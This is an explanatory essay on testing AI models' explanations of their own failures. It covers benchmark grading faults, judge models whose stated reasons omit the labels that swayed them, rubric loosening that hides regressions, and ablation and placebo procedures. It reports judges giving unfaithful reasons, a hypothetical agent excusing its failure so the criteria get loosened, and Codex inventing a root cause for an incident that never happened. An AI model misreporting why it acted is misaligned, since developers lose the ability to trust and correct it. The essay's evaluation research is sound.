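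Changing the scaffold accounted for 36 points of that 53-point gain. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's team, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 78 percent when it ran in Claude Code instead of the team's standard scaffold. Corrections to the grading then raised the score to 95 percent. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the public leaderboard, gives the same figures. A developer who found the grading faults first and stopped there would have missed the larger problem with the scaffold.

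To allow for small differences, the team ran each task by hand three times and accepted any answer within a range based on how much the results varied. When all three runs gave the same number, the range contained only that number, so an answer that differed only by rounding failed. Such faults were hard to notice at first because the best agents scored only about 20 percent when the team built the benchmark.

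Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who reported the faults, works for the company that made the model, so independent confirmation was important. The benchmark's team spent three days checking his results. They read Opus 4.5's responses to eight affected tasks, marked all eight correct, and removed another task because its dataset was no longer online. Neither account mentions asking Claude why it had failed. The reviewers could compare its answers directly with the task requirements. However, only Opus 4.5 has a hand-corrected score on the leaderboard, so its 95 percent isn't comparable with the other models' scores.

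OpenAI found similar faults on a larger scale in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public Python projects. An agent reads a description of a problem and edits the code, then a program runs tests that the agent can't see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems reviewed.

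In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required details that weren't in the description. The tests for one problem in Pylint, a code-checking tool, imported a function named get_annotation, so a correct fix without a function of that name failed with an import error. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. The tests for one problem in SymPy, a mathematics library, covered three bugs, but the description covered only one.

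An agent asked about the Pylint failure couldn't have identified the cause, because it never saw the tests. If the developer pasted in the import error, the agent could correctly point out that the description doesn't mention get_annotation, and the developer could confirm this by searching for the name. "The question was ambiguous" is a much weaker claim, because a model can find some ambiguity in almost any request. It is weaker still if the developer suggested it, since some models accept almost any cause a developer proposes.

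A model's own text did help OpenAI detect a different problem. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter named edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning text, GPT-5.2 mentioned that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1, which suggested that the model had seen the change during training. OpenAI then showed that models from three companies could reproduce details of some official fixes from memory. The reasoning text was useful because it contained a fact that OpenAI could check, and nobody had asked the model to explain a failure.

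OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and it withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents investigated by running tests and reading the code and earlier attempts. A researcher then made the final decision, and 200 tasks were identified as broken.

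Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as faulty. They judged each task from the description, the tests and the official fix before looking at the automated analysis, so a persuasive explanation couldn't shape their first impression. OpenAI relied heavily on models in this audit, but it had them investigate the code and tests and didn't rely on a failing model's explanation of its own failure. The other 445 tasks didn't receive this closer review, so they may contain more faults.

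Some faults in an evaluation let bad code pass. For 9.4 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the fault engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A developer who asks for explanations only after failures will miss these faults, and correcting only the faults that caused failures can raise the score but not lower it.

### What judges leave out of their reasons

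A developer may ask a judge to explain a grade, then rewrite the rubric to match the explanation. This helps only if the judge's stated reasons include what influenced its verdict. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah tested this in *The Silent Judge* (2025) by having GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts and briefly explain the choice. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added an invented label to each text, such as a statement that it was written in 1950 or in 2025, then swapped the labels.

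On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer 42 percent of the time, a shift of 30 percentage points. Labels that attributed one answer to an expert and the other to an unknown source produced a shift of 18 points. Neither judge mentioned a label in its reasons, which were about qualities such as clarity and completeness.

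A developer reading the stated reasons would not have learned that the date mattered, either for factual questions or for short stories. The prompt asked for only a brief reason, so a longer one might have mentioned the date. Preferring the newer answer to a factual question could be sensible, because one from 1950 may be out of date, but that defense is weak for short stories, where GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 16 points.

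*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six judges and more kinds of label. The table shows the results for short stories. Each shift is in percentage points, toward the story labelled 2025 or the one attributed to an educated author.

| Judge | Shift from date labels | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift from education labels | Reasons mentioning education |
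|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Two of the judges were more forthcoming on factual questions. Gemma's reasons mentioned the date 46 percent of the time and Qwen's 57 percent, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Reasons could also mention a label that had little effect. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen's reasons mentioned it 46 percent of the time on factual questions, yet swapping the labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. A developer who read those reasons would have suspected a strong bias where the experiment found almost none. (These are net shifts, so changes in opposite directions could have canceled out.)

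All six judges are now old, and each figure rests on 100 pairs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

### Rewriting the rubric to match the reason

Suppose a judge model compares two drafts of a help page, and its input includes each draft's date. It prefers the newer draft, and when the developer asks why, it says that draft is clearer. The developer rewrites the rubric to define clarity in detail. The dates are still in the input, so the judge can keep favoring newer drafts, and it will now cite the developer's definition as its reason. Deleting the dates would have been a better fix, but the judge's answer didn't mention them.

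*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether explicit criteria keep labels from swaying a judge. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, most with the same content in different words. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older summarizing software. When the judges saw no labels and gave a direct verdict, they almost never declared a tie, even though the summaries were equally good. When told to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, they declared a tie 71 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the model. A developer who saw that improvement might well conclude that the new rubric had fixed the judge.

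But the labels still influenced the verdicts. In another test, the judges gave a verdict with one set of labels, and the researchers then told them the labels had been swapped. The summaries hadn't changed, so a judge that ignored labels would have kept its verdict. Judges that gave direct verdicts changed them 76 to 85 percent of the time, and judges with explicit criteria did so 76 to 82 percent of the time. A stricter procedure reduced this to 5 to 22 percent. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it couldn't edit.

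Explicit criteria sometimes increased the bias toward longer summaries. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, its share of the verdicts rose by 4 to 11 points with direct verdicts, 9 to 14 points with explicit criteria, and 0 to 2 points with the fixed notes. A criterion such as completeness may give a judge another way to reward length. The researchers tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals, so small differences between these ranges may mean little.

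A new rubric may also change the verdicts less than its wording suggests. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria that clinicians had written for medical chatbots, without changing the chatbots' answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict on only 16.8 percent of the answers by a Gemma model and 32.2 percent of those by a Llama model.

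These figures may overstate the problem. An answer that recommends neither rest nor exercise fails both "recommends rest" and "recommends exercise", so a judge can be right to give the same verdict under both criteria. Both studies also used small models as judges, and stronger ones may follow a rubric more closely. Even so, a developer who edits a rubric needs to check which verdicts changed.

### How a loosened rubric hides failures

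A good evaluation can catch a harmful prompt edit because the score falls, but a harmful edit to the evaluation itself may raise the score.

Suppose HOAi had 100 test calls and a rubric that passes the agent only if it stays on the line until it has dealt with the caller's question. Seventy calls pass, 12 fail because the agent hangs up too early when the caller says "thank you", and 18 fail for other reasons. When the developer asks about one of the 12, the model answers that thanks are a normal end to a conversation and that the rubric did not require it to ignore them. The developer accepts this and adds an exception that lets the agent hang up once a caller says "thank you". The pass rate rises from 70 to 82 percent, although the calls are the same as before.

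A week later, the developer edits the prompt, and the agent starts hanging up in 13 more of the test calls when the caller says "thank you".

| | Original rubric | Loosened rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt edit | 70% | 82% |
| After the prompt edit | 57% | 82% |

The original rubric would have shown a drop of 13 points, but the loosened one shows no change. Anyone comparing the recorded scores, 70 percent at first and 82 percent now, would wrongly conclude that the agent had improved.

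The developer can guard against this by scoring the old calls with the new rubric too. The change in the recorded score then splits into two parts:

new score − old score = change due to the calls + change due to the rubric

Here both sets of calls score 82 percent under the new rubric, so all 12 points come from the change in rubric. Scoring the new calls with the original rubric would also show the fall to 57 percent.

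An expert's grades provide another check, as long as the developer doesn't change them to match the new rubric. OpenAI's guide to the evaluation flywheel recommends measuring a judge's agreement with the expert separately for outputs the expert failed and outputs the expert passed. A useless judge can still have high overall accuracy. If 95 of 100 outputs are good, a judge that passes everything is 95 percent accurate but catches no failures.

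If an expert had graded the original HOAi calls and agreed with the original rubric, a judge that applied the loosened rubric perfectly would accept all 70 good calls but reject only 18 of the 30 bad ones. OpenAI also advises developers to tune a judge on one set of graded examples and run it once, at the end, on a held-out set.

### When the criteria should change

Developers can't entirely avoid changing their criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each one. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with those marks. In the study, nine people who use language models in their work tried the tool.

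Grading outputs helped the participants decide on the criteria they needed for grading. Even those who graded some outputs first went on to refine their criteria, and participants sometimes changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before seeing outputs.

The study was small, and the researchers supplied the task. It shows how people arrive at criteria, but not whether their later criteria were better. Still, its conclusion fits what happened at HOAi. After Lai's fix, the agent asked whether the caller's question had been resolved, though the caller had not yet asked one. Few developers would think to write a criterion against that in advance, but it is an obvious one to add after reading the reply.

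In EvalGen, a person decides whether an output is good, and the criteria change to fit that decision. A developer who excuses a failure changes the criteria to fit the model's reason for passing the output, even though the output is still bad. In the HOAi example, nobody who listened to the 12 calls would have thought the agent had handled them well.

Developers can also check which way the score moves. A developer who refines a criterion honestly applies it to every output, including those that passed before, so some revisions should lower the score. If every revision turns failures into passes, the developer may be making excuses, but the test may also have been too strict, as parts of CORE-Bench were.

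Anthropic proposes a more direct standard for a good task. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on it, and its description should make clear everything the grader checks. Anthropic adds that a task is usually broken when a leading model fails it in every one of many attempts. The Pylint tests clearly fall short of this standard, as did several tasks from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. The instructions for those METR tasks were to reach a certain score, but agents had to exceed it to pass. A model that blamed the test for its failure on one of them would have been right, and a developer could have confirmed this by comparing the instructions with the grader.

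Reading the task doesn't always show whether the evaluation should change. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer than the expected one. If the test is meant to measure how well the agent helps customers, the developer should change it. If it is meant to measure whether the agent does what the airline intended, the failure was real, and the developer should keep the test and close the loophole in the policy. The model could explain why it used the loophole, but the developer would still have to decide what the test was for.

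## How can a developer test an explanation before acting on it?

A developer can test a model's explanation by removing the cause it names and counting how often the failure still happens. When the failure is common, this may take only a few dozen runs of each version of the prompt. Even an explanation that sounds right is worth testing, because experiments on how people read explanations suggest that they can't reliably judge whether one is correct by how it sounds.

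### Why an untested explanation convinces

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers scored how well people told right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The probabilities the models computed for their own answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had useful information that their explanations didn't convey.

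When the researchers then varied the length of the explanations, longer ones made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. These models are old, and most participants lacked expertise in the subjects. A developer knows the prompt much better than these participants knew the subjects, but may know just as little about why the model behaved as it did.

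Programmers can also like an explanation that doesn't help them. In an experiment in *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers fixed faulty Python code using either the standard error messages or a language model's rewrites of them. They viewed the rewrites more favorably but did not reliably fix more bugs, work faster or need fewer attempts with them.

A wrong diagnosis can do harm. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave 25 programmers nine faulty programs and up to two hours to fix them. Ten could consult GPT-4o mini, and 15 had no AI. A program prover checked mathematically whether each fix met the program's specification. The programmers without AI solved more tasks correctly and got fewer wrong.

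Screen recordings showed programmers caught in what Huang and colleagues call a "hallucination loop", in which the model suggested a plausible but wrong fix, the prover rejected it, and the programmer kept trying variations on the same idea. Some programmers misled the model by basing their questions on their own theory, such as that the specification was at fault. No programmer who used AI solved the hardest task. However, the groups were too small for statistical tests, and beginners did seem to benefit from AI on simple bugs. *PACE-LM* (2023) gives a similar example from cloud computing, in which GPT-4 named a cause so far from the real one that following it would have led engineers away from the repair.

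Having a second model check the explanation may not help. In an experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), model judges gave wrong answers a higher average confidence rating when they received the fullest explanations (3.90, up from 3.46). But their confidence also matched their accuracy a little better, so the explanations had some use.

The programmers in Huang's study used a prover, so they found out when a fix was wrong. Nothing comparable exists for prompts, and because a model's output varies from run to run, a useless edit often appears to succeed.

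### A procedure for testing a named cause

Suppose an online shop's assistant often leaves the return deadline out of its answers. When the developer asks why, the model's output gives the 50-word limit on answers in its system prompt as the cause. The table uses invented numbers to show how the developer could test this explanation.

| Step | In the example | What the step rules out |
|---|---|---|
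| 1. Save the exact context | Store the full request, including the shop's returns policy | A difference in the input that nobody noticed |
| 2. Rerun it unchanged | The deadline is missing from 20 of 50 answers | A rare accident that would have gone away without an edit |
| 3. Turn the explanation into a prediction | "Without the limit, the deadline will be missing from fewer than 10 of 50" | An explanation that fits any result |
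| 4. Remove the named cause alone | Delete the limit, and the deadline is missing from 4 of 50 | A phantom cause |
| 5. Try a placebo edit | Delete a rule about greetings instead, and the deadline is missing from 19 of 50 | An improvement that any edit of that size would bring |
| 6. Try the fix on held-out cases | Exempt deadlines from the limit, and 3 of 50 new questions fail, compared with 18 of 50 under the old prompt | A fix that works only for the saved request |
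| 7. Withdraw the fix | Remove the exemption, and 21 of 50 fail again | A change in the model or servers that happened at the same time |

The saved request has to include the tool definitions, tool results and settings, and keep each instruction in its original place. With GPT-6.2, for example, OpenAI adds the text of a request's top-level "instructions" field after the conversation. A developer who copies those instructions into a message at the start would test a different context.

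A developer can also look for new possible causes while rerunning a failed case. OpenAI recommends streaming summaries of the model's reasoning during these reruns. If the word limit appears in the summaries of both failed and successful runs, it is less likely to be the cause, though only the ablation can rule it out.

The developer should write down the prediction before seeing the results, and include a number so that the results can contradict it. "The word limit contributed" would fit almost any outcome, because the developer could call even a small drop a contribution.

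The developer should remove the named cause without adding anything. If the developer deletes the limit and also writes "always state the deadline", the new sentence might fix the failure by itself. Sometimes the explanation is that something was missing, such as a returns policy that the assistant never received. The developer can test this by adding the policy, and the placebo edit is then a document of similar length about something else.

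Deleting a line from an earlier message also makes GPT-6.2's API drop saved reasoning text, which can spoil this comparison. A placebo edit in the same place has the same side effect, so the placebo edit, not the original conversation, is the fair baseline for the ablation.

Held-out cases show whether the fix works beyond the failure that prompted it. Huang and colleagues call a fix valid if the program runs and the observed failures are gone, and correct only if the underlying fault is gone too. Their extreme example of a valid but incorrect fix is code that returns the expected result for the failing inputs and otherwise behaves as before. The equivalent in a prompt would be "If a customer asks about returning boots, mention the 30 days." The held-out cases should include questions the assistant already answered well, because the fix may have made those answers worse.

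A developer who tests the old prompt in the morning and the new one in the afternoon might be comparing two sets of servers. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, for example, could have made a useless edit look successful this way. Alternating between the two prompts makes this mistake less likely, and the developer can also remove the fix to check whether the failure returns.

### When the edit works but the explanation is still in doubt

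Passing these tests shows that the edit works, but not necessarily that the explanation is true. The exemption mentions deadlines, so it might remind the model to include them even if the word limit had never mattered. The developer can't distinguish these possibilities by getting good results on held-out cases or by seeing the failure return after removing the exemption.

Deleting the limit and comparing the result with a placebo edit gives better evidence for the explanation, but leaves some doubt about why the limit matters. The model might run out of room, or a rule about length might make it assume the customer wants only the main point. The developer can look for a prediction on which the two accounts differ. If room is the problem, a limit of 100 words should cause fewer failures than a limit of 50, and a limit of 25 should cause more. If any mention of length is enough, the failure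 rate should stay near 40 percent at all three limits.

This further test is worth running if the developer plans to apply the explanation elsewhere, for example by removing word limits from every prompt the company uses.

### How many runs are enough?

One successful rerun is weak evidence that an edit worked. In another invented case, an output fails 40 percent of the time and an edit has no effect. The edited prompt will still pass one rerun 60 percent of the time and three in a row 22 percent of the time (0.6³). If the developer tries six useless edits, the chance that at least one passes three in a row is 1 − (1 − 0.216)⁶, or about 77 percent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about the similar mistake of looking at several results and then reporting the best one.

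Bayes' rule shows how much a series of successes should raise a developer's confidence in the explanation. Suppose the named cause has a 30 percent chance of being right, a fix based on the right cause passes 95 percent of runs, and a fix based on a wrong cause changes nothing and passes 60 percent. After n passes in a row:

P(right) = 0.3 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.7 × 0.6ⁿ)

One pass raises the chance that the explanation is right from 30 to about 40 percent, and five passes raise it to about 81 percent. These figures assume that a wrong explanation always leads to a useless edit, but prompt optimizers have improved prompts using false information. The last column of the table therefore assumes that half of the wrong explanations lead to an edit that works as well as one based on the right explanation.

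| Passes in a row | Chance the explanation is right, if wrong ones never lead to a working fix | Chance it is right, if half of the wrong ones do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 34% |
| 3 | 63% | 41% |
| 5 | 81% | 44% |
| 10 | 98% | 46% |

In the last column, the chance never rises above about 46 percent, no matter how many times the developer reruns the fix. To raise it further, the developer needs an ablation and a placebo edit.

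Most fixes reduce a failure without eliminating it, so developers usually have to compare two failure rates. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each version:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the edit, and p̄ is their average. The number 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the edit does nothing, and 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂. Detecting a fall from 40 to 10 percent takes about 32 runs per version, while a fall from 10 to 5 percent takes about 435 because the difference is much smaller.

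A developer may be able to afford 435 short chatbot replies, but usually not 435 hour-long agent runs. The developer can save money by replaying only the suspect step from its saved context, or by looking for a saved request that triggers the failure more often. Neither shortcut measures how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

Developers who compare average scores on a large test suite need fewer repetitions, because each covers many tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs per agent, and a gain of 1 point about 36. These figures assume the median variation observed in the study. With the lowest observed variation, 8 runs would be enough to detect a gain of 1 point. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that scores from single runs on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who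 runs the suite once before an edit and once after it could easily mistake this variation for an improvement.

Showing that one method of improving agents is better than another takes more work, because each run repeats the whole process of revising the agent. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers on such methods and found a median of 3.4 points. Confirming a margin of that size would take 5 independent runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Confirming a margin of 1.2 points, the lower quartile, would take 33 and 181 runs respectively.

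### Why the same request gives different outputs

Some APIs let developers turn off the random choice of tokens by setting the temperature to zero. The software then always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should give identical replies, but in practice the replies often differ.

The same prompt can produce different replies because the result depends on how busy the server is, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change the answer. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the model's calculations. The change rarely matters,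 but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can determine which one the model outputs, and the rest of the reply follows from that token.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were always the same. Starting at the 103rd, 992 replies gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to generate 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42.

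Developers who run their own servers can make this trade, but customers of a hosted model generally can't. With GPT-6.2, they also can't set the temperature or request token probabilities, because OpenAI tells developers to leave both options out of their requests. Without those probabilities, a developer can't estimate the chance of a failure from a single reply and has to count failures over repeated runs.

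Small differences can grow over a long run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment in which repeated runs of coding agents diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. A stable average can also hide a lot of variation in individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a test in which researchers ran the same GLM-5.1 agent five times on 32 scenarios. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but it passed 16 of the scenarios in some runs and failed them in others. The researchers chose a mid-range model because it would show such variation, so a stronger one might be steadier.

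*ORAgentBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in Claude Code on planning and optimization problems. Over three runs, the agent solved 18 of the 32 easy tasks at least once but only 7 every time. A developer who looked at only one run might therefore ask the agent to explain a mistake it often doesn't make.

### Choosing a placebo edit

Models also react to prompt changes that shouldn't matter. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character separating the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and changes in spacing lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models tested, and that commercial frontier models were also susceptible. Padding the prompt with extra text lowered performance by up to 27 percent. Paraphrases written by a language model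 made little difference.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two small models on science questions and found that paraphrases lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points, though some answers changed from wrong to right. A developer who tries a new wording only on failed cases will see the answers it corrects but miss any correct answers it makes wrong, so almost any rewording can look like a fix.

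A placebo edit should therefore change the prompt about as much as the real edit does. In *Compared to What?* (2026), the researchers calculated what share of the prompt's tokens the real edit changed, then had a model paraphrase the prompt, keeping its meaning but changing a similar share. As a simpler alternative, they added a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt. They also reran the unchanged prompt, and suggest that the effect of a real edit should exceed the ordinary variation between reruns.

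A paraphrase is a suitable placebo for an edit that rewords an existing rule. If the fix adds a paragraph, the placebo should add one too, since padding alone can change performance. But an irrelevant paragraph may be too easy to beat because it makes the prompt worse. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small models that repair their own code, describes a stricter control that keeps the format of the feedback but swaps in error information from a different task. In the shop example, the developer could add a rule that the model wrote after an unrelated failure, perhaps one about delivery addresses. The rule would look like a real fix and contain sensible advice, but it would not address deadlines or length.

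Trying several placebo edits is better than trying one, because any single edit may help or hurt by accident. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes BenchDrift, a method that rewrites test problems without changing their meaning and reports the worst and best accuracy along with the original score. A developer could do the same with harmless versions of the system prompt. If the fix scores no higher than the best of these, there is little reason to think its content caused any improvement.

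### Better ways to ask

The wording of the question affects how easily a developer can test the answer. "Why did you do this?" implies that there is a single explanation, and a model can supply one even when there isn't. In a report by *Causely* (2026), a company that sells software for diagnosing outages, someone asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for the root cause of an incident that had not happened. Codex found connection errors in the logs of a shop's checkout service and blamed them on another service that had restarted 74 minutes earlier.

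When the agent could also use Causely's software, a result of "no active root cause" gave it grounds to conclude that nothing was wrong. Causely was testing its own product, so its scores need independent confirmation. But developers can also let a model report no cause for free, by asking what in the context might have caused the output and telling the model to answer "nothing" if it finds no good candidate.

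Asking the model which instructions conflict is narrower than asking why it failed, and the developer can check the answer by reading the prompt. But a real conflict may be harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement using the new prompt optimizer* starts with a deliberately contradictory prompt for writing a program that finds the most common words in a text. The prompt calls for exact results but permits approximate methods, and calls for reading the input once but allows rereading. The guide warns that such contradictions can lead to subtle errors.

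OpenAI had GPT-5 write 30 programs with this prompt and 30 with an improved version. All 60 gave exact results, so the contradictions caused no errors in the output. The programs from the improved prompt used 84 percent less memory on average, but that prompt also contained new rules about memory and a complete sample program, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from removing the contradictions.

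The developer could also ask the model to list five possible causes and a test for each. *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020) provides some indirect evidence for this. The study asked 20 developers to fix three small web programs each. For some tasks, developers received two possible causes with instructions for testing each. For others, they received two suspect locations in the code, or no help. In each pair of suggestions, only the first was wrong.

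Developers fixed 16 of 20 programs when they had possible causes to test, 13 of 20 when they had suspect locations, and 11 of 20 with no help. After adjusting for experience and task difficulty, Alaboudi and LaToza estimate that having the possible causes multiplied the odds of success by about six. With so few developers, the true effect could be much smaller. Without help, developers thought of a median of two causes per bug, and 39 percent of all their suggestions were right, so a list of possible causes could help by including some they would have missed.

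The researchers took the right cause from a published answer, so every list contained it, but a model's list of five may omit it. A long list can also waste time if the model doesn't rank it. In Huang's study, GPT-4o mini gave one programmer several possible fixes for the hardest task, including the right one, but the programmer gave up before reaching it. It makes sense to ask the model to rank the causes by likelihood, then start with the tests that are easiest to run.

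The developer also needs to check that each proposed test could produce evidence against its cause. For example, if the failure continues after the developer deletes the word limit, the limit is probably not the cause. Testing five causes raises the chance of a false alarm. If none of them matters and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 23 percent. Before changing the prompt, the developer should therefore use fresh runs to repeat whichever test seemed to identify the cause.
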